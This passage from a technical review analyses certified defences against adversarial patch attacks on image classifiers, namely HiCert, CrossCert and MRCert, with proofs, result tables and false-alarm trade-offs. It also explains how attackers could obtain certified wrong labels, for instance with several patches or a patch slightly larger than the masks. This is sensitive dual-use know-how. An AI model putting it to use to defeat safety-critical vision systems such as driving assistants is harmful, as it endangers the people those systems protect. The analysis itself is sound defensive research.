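| PatchGuard++, BagNet-33, τ = 0.5 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| ViP | 83.7% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 82.5% | 61.4% | 77.9% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.5% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 42.4% |
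| An alarm on every image, HiCert's network | 82.5% | 0% | 82.5% | 0% |

The last row is HiCert with τ = 1. By the published measures, it has higher certified accuracy than every real defence in the table and no gap between its clean and certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues present as a main result that HiCert narrows this gap to 0.1 points, from 9.1 for ViP. HiCert reaches the 0.1-point gap at τ = 0.9, where 83.4% of correctly classified images cause a false alarm.

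HiCert's proof still holds under the definition of certified detection that Zhou and colleagues chose, which sets no limit on false alarms. They acknowledge that other definitions, including those used for ScaleCert and PatchGuard++, also require that the defence raise no alarm on the clean images it certifies. Under that stricter requirement, only 42.4% of images would count as certified at τ = 0.8.

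### Attacks on certified detectors

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the defences, which they believe nobody had done before for certified detection. They used 500 images from each of the three datasets and patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide. For each image, they ran a gradient-based attack from 80 random starts with 150 steps each, and checked after every step whether the current patch got past each defence. A defence failed on an image if any patched version received a wrong label without an alarm.

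The HiCert paper highlights an ImageNet comparison in which HiCert withstood the attack on 94% of images and PatchGuard++ on at most 49.4%, both at τ = 0.8, while one-mask agreement withstood it on 67.2%. The paper gives these figures without a patch size. It is probably one of the two larger sizes, because one-mask agreement certifies 69.3% of the test set against 32-pixel patches and a certified image cannot fail, so its result at that size should be at least 69.3%. However, a sample of 500 could differ from the full test set by a few points.

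Across the three patch sizes, the one-mask predictions did not all agree for more than a quarter of the ImageNet images, 18.6% to 27.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and 6.8% to 18.8% of the road signs. HiCert withstood the attack on more than 80% of images for every dataset and patch size.

With 32-pixel patches, the attack succeeded on nearly every ImageNet and CIFAR-100 image that lacked one-mask agreement. The proof's worst-case assumption is therefore close to what an attacker can achieve on these two datasets, although McCoyd and colleagues had suspected that many images without a certificate are secure anyway. The assumption is more pessimistic for the road signs, but even there the attack succeeded on more than a quarter of the images without agreement.

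The attack had full access to the network but was not designed to defeat any of the defences, so a better one could lower all these success rates. Against HiCert, it would be designed to make the predictions on all views agree with high confidence. But with 32-pixel patches and τ = 0.8, no attack can succeed on more than the 6.2% of test images that have no certificate.

The comparison also favours defences that raise many alarms. Some of the failures of one-mask agreement happen without an attack, because it mislabels 6.6% of clean ImageNet images and raises no alarm.

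### When more alarms are worth having

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety should come before convenience where a mistake is dangerous. They point to nuclear power stations, which interrupt production for maintenance, and to earthquake warning systems, which tolerate many false alerts. They also recommend judging a detector by the labels it returns without an alarm. At τ = 0.8, HiCert returns a label without an alarm for 43.5% of clean ImageNet images, and 97.5% of those labels are correct. One-mask agreement returns one for 75.9% of the images, with 91.3% of the labels correct.

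The HiCert paper's best example is a checkpoint where a classifier identifies faces or objects. Staff already check everybody, so an alarm only means that a person gets the usual inspection. If the classifier raises no alarm for two people in five and is very reliable about them, staff can spend less time on those two.

The argument is weaker where an alarm interrupts an automated process. Huang and colleagues suggest that a driving assistant could hand control to the driver when it cannot verify a prediction, but a driver who had to take over at almost every second road sign would probably switch the assistant off. Zhou and colleagues propose taking several pictures in quick succession, because HiCert often raises an alarm on one image and not on a very similar one. This would reduce false alarms but also give an attacker several chances. The guarantee would hold only if every picture the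 system might accept came from a certified scene.

The same choice exists for attacks that change the whole image slightly. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably rejects every such attack up to a given size but allows false alarms. It contrasts this with detectors that guarantee that anything they flag is an attack, and bases the choice between them on which error would do more harm.

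In HiCert, the defender makes this choice by setting τ. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of certified images and the false-alarm rate both change little as τ increases to about 0.4, then rise steadily until 0.8, after which false alarms increase sharply. They suggest values around 0.8 for safety-critical uses and lower ones where false alarms cause serious problems. Since the same τ produced such different false-alarm rates on different networks, a defender would have to measure both rates on their own network before choosing τ.

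## Certificates for inputs in use, with CrossCert and MRCert

PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet test images, but a user can't tell from that figure whether the certification covers a given unlabelled photograph, which may already contain a patch.

### What a test-set percentage tells a user

If clean images in use resemble the test images, PatchCleanser will return the correct label for at least about 62% of them under any allowed attack. This is a long-run average, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the scenes. PatchCleanser certified only 4% of test images of computer screens, so an attacker who put patches only on screens could cause errors far more often. Xiang and colleagues present the 62% figure as an estimate, with no guarantee for "individual images in the wild".

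A user could still run a certification test on the photograph itself. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) shows what a pass would prove. Let z be the input, x the clean image behind it and g(z) the defence's answer for z. If z and x differ only inside one allowed patch, then x is one of the patched versions of z, because restoring the original pixels in that region turns z into x. A recovery certificate for z proves that g gives the same answer for z and every patched version of it, so g(x) = g(z).

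The user then knows that no attacker has changed the defence's answer, but the answer can still be wrong because the defence may mislabel the clean image.

Detection certificates don't work this way. The classifier labels the stop sign "speed limit" under one of 36 masks, so an attacker can place a patch in the area that mask covers and make every view "speed limit". The attacked photograph then passes one-mask agreement on the model's own prediction, and the certificate is valid because any patch that changed the label "speed limit" would cause an alarm. One such patch would restore the clean photograph, so the clean photograph would cause an alarm, but the user has the attacked one, which doesn't. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a detection check would need both images.

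A tester can estimate in advance how often attacked inputs will receive a recovery certificate by testing clean images against two patches at once. One stands for the attacker's patch and the other for the patch the certificate must allow for. Yatsura and colleagues did this for semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Their defence hides most of the image, uses another network to fill in the gaps, and takes a vote on each pixel. In what they call a toy example, it certified 42% of pixels on average against two patches covering 0.1% of the image, and 46% against a single patch five times that size.

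### CrossCert's two promises

CrossCert runs two recovery defences on each image. One is PatchCleanser, and the other takes a vote among predictions made from narrow strips of the image, as de-randomized smoothing does. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if the vote gives a different one.

Zhou and colleagues define two certificates for a clean image. The detection certificate guarantees that every patch that changes the label causes an alarm. The stronger one, which they call unwavering, guarantees that no patch can change the label or cause an alarm.

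An image gets the unwavering certificate if both defences certify recovery and agree on the label. No patch can then change either answer, so the two still match.

For detection, a recovery certificate for one of the two defences is enough. If PatchCleanser has the certificate, a patch cannot change its label. If only the vote has it, and both defences agree on the clean image, a patch that changes PatchCleanser's label makes that label differ from the vote's, which raises an alarm.

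CrossCert can also certify detection when neither defence certifies recovery, provided that no patch can fool both in the same way. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels an attacker might get from each defence:

- For PatchCleanser, a wrong label goes on the list if the classifier gives it to the clean image under one or two masks that together hide the patch.
- For the vote, a wrong label goes on the list if its untouched votes, plus all the votes the patch can affect, at least equal the untouched votes for the defence's clean label. The clean label itself also goes on the list.

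If the two lists never share a wrong label for the same patch position, the image gets a detection certificate. Suppose a patch on a stop sign can affect 60 votes, and the remaining votes are 100 for "stop", 50 for "speed limit" and 14 for "yield". The attacker could raise "speed limit" to 110 votes but "yield" only to 74, so only "speed limit" is on the vote's list. If "yield" is the only wrong label on PatchCleanser's list, the attacker can fool either defence but not both with the same label.

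This argument needs a small change to PatchCleanser. When no minority view passes the second round, PatchCleanser returns the most common label, but its list does not restrict that label. CrossCert therefore raises an alarm instead. To prevent such alarms on certified images, Zhou and colleagues apply the second round to every masked view, not only those in the minority.

They conjecture that this never changes the returned label, and a short argument proves it. If the views with masks M and N both pass, each has the same label as the view with both masks, so the two labels are equal. So if a minority view passes, every other view that passes has the same label. If no minority view passes, both versions return the most common label.

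### What the stronger promise costs

The table gives CrossCert's results with a vision transformer. Clean accuracy ignores alarms.

| Dataset | Patch, share of pixels | Clean accuracy | Detection certificate | Recovery certificate from PatchCleanser | Unwavering certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
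| ImageNet | 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% |

On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the share of images with a detection certificate is lower than for the one-mask methods, PatchCensor (66.2%) and ViP (74.0%), in the same experiments. Those two methods can't provide the stronger guarantee, because they raise an alarm whenever an attack changes the label of a certified image.

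PatchCleanser alone never raises an alarm, so the 57.8% of images it certifies all meet the definition of unwavering. Adding the vote lets CrossCert certify detection for another 5.3% of images. But CrossCert can no longer rule out alarms on 18.3% of images, though it still returns the correct label for them. An unwavering certificate requires both defences, and the vote is the weaker one. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and a 2.4% patch, only 8.7% of images got an unwavering certificate, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to their training settings.

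At least 39.5% of clean ImageNet images therefore get the correct label without an alarm. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the other clean images trigger an alarm. The absence of an alarm also proves nothing about a particular input, since the clean image behind it may have had no certificate.

### Why an attacked image fails the two-mask test

MRCert, a later method from the same group at City University of Hong Kong, gives a certificate for the input the user actually has. *MRCert* first shows why PatchCleanser's test can't do this.

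The user doesn't know the true label, so the test has to use the model's own prediction. An input z passes if f(z_{M,N}) = f(z) for all masks M and N in the covering set. Suppose the clean image x passes, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the classifier's label, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). Some mask H covers the patch, and therefore

f(x′_H) = f(x_H) = f(x) ≠ f(x′).

The test checks the view with H (the case M = N = H), so the attacked image x′ fails and cannot be certified. PatchCleanser's proof uses this same view to recover the correct label.

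The proof relies on comparing the masked views with the unmasked image. A test could instead require only that the masked views agree with each other, which is enough for the double-masking proof. An attacked image could then pass if the patch changed the label of the unmasked image but not of any masked view. Dropping the comparison would help only against weak attacks, because an attacker with full control would also change the label of a masked view in which the patch is visible.

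### Why two patches come into it

To certify an attacked image x′, a defence must give the same answer for every image that differs from x′ by one patch. These include the clean image, but also images that keep the attacker's patch and add a second one elsewhere, and so differ from the clean image by two patches. The defence must return the original label for these two-patch images too, even if nobody ever makes one.

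PatchCleanser can protect a clean image against two patches by treating each pair of masks as a single mask. But the enlarged test still requires the prediction on every masked view to match the prediction on the unmasked input, so the attacked image still fails it. MRCert instead uses different tests for inputs that look clean and inputs that look attacked.

### MRCert's recovery rule

Given an input z, MRCert works through four steps:

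1. Screen the input with up to two masks. If every view has the same label as z itself, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask M under which the label stays the same whichever two further masks the defence adds. If there is one, return the label under M.
3. Otherwise, look for two different masks under which the label stays the same whichever two further masks the defence adds. If there are any, return the label under those two.
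4. If nothing passes, return the label of z without masks.

Suppose a patch on a stop sign changes the predicted label to "speed limit". The screening fails because the model still predicts "stop" for the view that hides the patch. If the prediction for that view stays "stop" under any two further masks, step 2 returns "stop".

PatchCleanser adds only one further mask at this point, which would be unsafe if the image had two patches. The attacker could choose a mask M that hides neither patch. Any single further mask would leave at least one patch visible, so every view in the test could have the attacker's label. When the defence adds two further masks, some pair hides both patches and exposes the false label.

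### The certificates and their proof

An input that passes the screening gets a certificate if the label also stays the same under every choice of three masks. An input that reaches step 2 gets a certificate if there is a mask M under which the label stays the same no matter which three further masks the defence adds. Inputs labelled in steps 3 and 4 never get a certificate.

In the proof for the attacked input, suppose z passes the test with mask M and label c. Let w be any image that differs from z only inside one patch, and let H be a mask that covers this patch. Any view that includes H is the same for w and z, so every view of w with M, H and up to two further masks has label c.

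If w passes the screening, its label equals the label under M and H, which is c. If step 2 returns a label using some mask A, that label stays the same when M and H are added, so it is c. The same holds if step 3 returns a label using two masks A and B. One of these steps must return a label, because M and H together pass step 3 (or M alone passes step 2, if M and H are the same mask). MRCert therefore returns c for w.

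The certificate for inputs that pass the screening has a similar but shorter proof that adds only H. In both cases w can be the clean image, so the defence gives the same answer for the input as for the clean image.

A tester can also find the clean images whose attacked versions all receive certificates. If the classifier gives a clean image the same label under every set of four masks, then the mask that hides the attacker's patch passes the test in place of M, whatever the patch is. *MRCert* calls such images round-trip certified and takes this measure from Yatsura and colleagues.

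This guarantee holds only if either test can certify an input, regardless of which step produced the label. MRCert's main theorem allows this, but the definition of the certificate ties each test to its own step. Under that definition, an attacker could leave every label under one or two masks unchanged and alter one under three masks. The input would then lose its certificate, although its label would still be correct.

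### When the input has more than one patch

MRCert assumes that every input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch of the allowed size, so its proof doesn't apply to an image with two patches. An attacker may then get a certificate for a wrong label if the classifier mislabels the clean image when masks hide both patches.

Images that keep their label under any four masks are harder to exploit, because an attacker needs at least four patches to produce a certified wrong label on them. With three patches, both tests include a view that hides them all. Four patches are enough if they are so far apart that no three masks hide them all, since the attacker then controls every view in the three-mask test and can give every view the same wrong label.

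A single patch slightly larger than the masks are designed for can have the same effect. PatchCleanser's 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart. If a 33-pixel patch starts at pixel 32 on both axes, each of its corners lies under a different mask, so hiding the whole patch takes four masks. With this mask set, MRCert could certify a wrong label for any photograph, however well the classifier handles masks.

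*MRCert* sketches an extension to N patches, in which a round-trip certificate requires agreement under 2N masks, but leaves the formal proof to future work.

### Counting the masked views

The number of views grows quickly with the number of masks applied at once. The table gives the number of different combinations for PatchCleanser's usual set of 36 masks and for a set of 12.

| Task | Most masks at once | Views, 36 masks | Views, 12 masks |
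|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the input | 2 | 666 | 78 |
| Recover from one patch, or certify an input that looks clean | 3 | 7,806 | 298 |
| Recover from two patches, or certify an input that looks attacked | 4 | 66,711 | 793 |

MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 ImageNet test images on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. *MRCert* reports 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. With 36 masks, MRCert would have to check 100 times as many views as PatchCleanser, which would take more than five months at the same speed. The experiments must therefore have used far fewer masks, but the paper does not state how many.

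The base model may explain this. MRCert uses the transformer from PatchCURE, the faster form of PatchCleanser that runs the first part of the network only once. The experiments use a version labeled "14x1", which probably means that its first half processes the image in 14 vertical strips, each one token (16 pixels) wide. A 32-pixel patch touches at most three strips, so masks three strips wide need only 12 positions. That gives 793 views per image at about 3 milliseconds each, which is plausible because only the second half of the network runs again.

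A result from PatchCURE also fits this reading. Its condition for two patches is the same as MRCert's round-trip condition, and it certified no images against two 48-pixel patches. A 48-pixel patch can touch four strips, so four masks can hide all 14 strips and leave nothing to classify.

### Results on attacked images

*MRCert* reports an attack on 500 random images from each of three datasets, with the same number of random starts and steps as in the HiCert experiments. The attack had full access to the base model and kept the worst patch for each image, but it did not target the recovery rule.

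The main measure is adversarial certified accuracy, the share of patched images mislabelled by the base model for which the defence returns the true label with a certificate. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, the base model labelled 14.6% of the patched images correctly and mislabelled the other 427. MRCert returned the true label with a certificate for 150 of those 427 images (35.1%).

| ImageNet patch width | Defence | Correct label | Correct label with certificate | Adversarial certified accuracy |
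|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |

PatchCURE's zeros in the last column follow from the definitions. PatchCURE certifies an input only if every masked view gets the same label as the unmasked input, and it then returns that label. The measure counts only inputs whose unmasked label is wrong, so any of them that PatchCURE certifies gets a wrong answer. Xiang and colleagues designed the certificate for labelled clean images and made no claim about attacked ones.

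PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often than MRCert, by 5 points for the smaller patches and 13 for the larger ones. Its users get more correct answers under this attack but can't tell which ones to rely on.

On ImageNette, the easier ten-class dataset, MRCert's adversarial certified accuracy was 88.1% with 16-pixel patches and 80.2% with 32-pixel ones. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 41.5% to 46.6% as the patch grew. The smaller CIFAR-10 patches fooled the base model on only a third of the images, and those were presumably the hardest to protect, which would explain the lower accuracy.

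### Comparison with smoothing

Smoothing defences can certify attacked images without any special rule. Their usual test requires a lead of more than 2Δ votes, where Δ is the number of votes a patch can affect, and the correct label can keep such a lead even after an attack. An attack can reduce the lead by up to 2Δ votes, so a clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ for every attacked version of it to pass.

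This condition is hard to meet. MRCert's experiments take their smoothing defence from CrossCert, with strips 19 pixels wide. If the strips move one pixel at a time, a 32-pixel patch affects 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 votes. The lead on the clean image must then be more than 200 votes.

The next table gives results on the full set of clean ImageNet images. The last column is the share of images that are round-trip certified. This is a lower bound on the share that would get both the correct label and a certificate under the worst possible patch.

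| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified on the clean image | Certified under every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Smoothing | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | Smoothing | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

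MRCert keeps nearly all of PatchCURE's clean accuracy, but certifies fewer clean images because it needs agreement under three masks instead of two. The share certified falls by 5.7 points for 16-pixel patches and 13.9 points for 32-pixel patches. In the experiments, 44.2% and 24.8% of attacked images received a correct certified label, but a stronger attack could lower these figures towards 38.7% and 15.6%.

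MRCert's main advantage over smoothing is clean accuracy, which is about 10 points higher on ImageNet. Its lead in certificates is smaller and inconsistent. With 32-pixel patches, smoothing certifies slightly more clean ImageNet images, and on CIFAR-10 the two methods certify almost the same share under every attack (28.6% for smoothing and 28.2% for MRCert).

Clean accuracy also affects how far a user can trust a certificate. *MRCert* warns that an attacker can get a certificate for a wrong label if a smoothing defence already mislabels the clean image. The same is true of MRCert, since its certificate proves only that the label matches the one for the clean image. On ImageNet, smoothing mislabels 28.6% of clean images and MRCert mislabels 18.7%, so this could happen on fewer images with MRCert.
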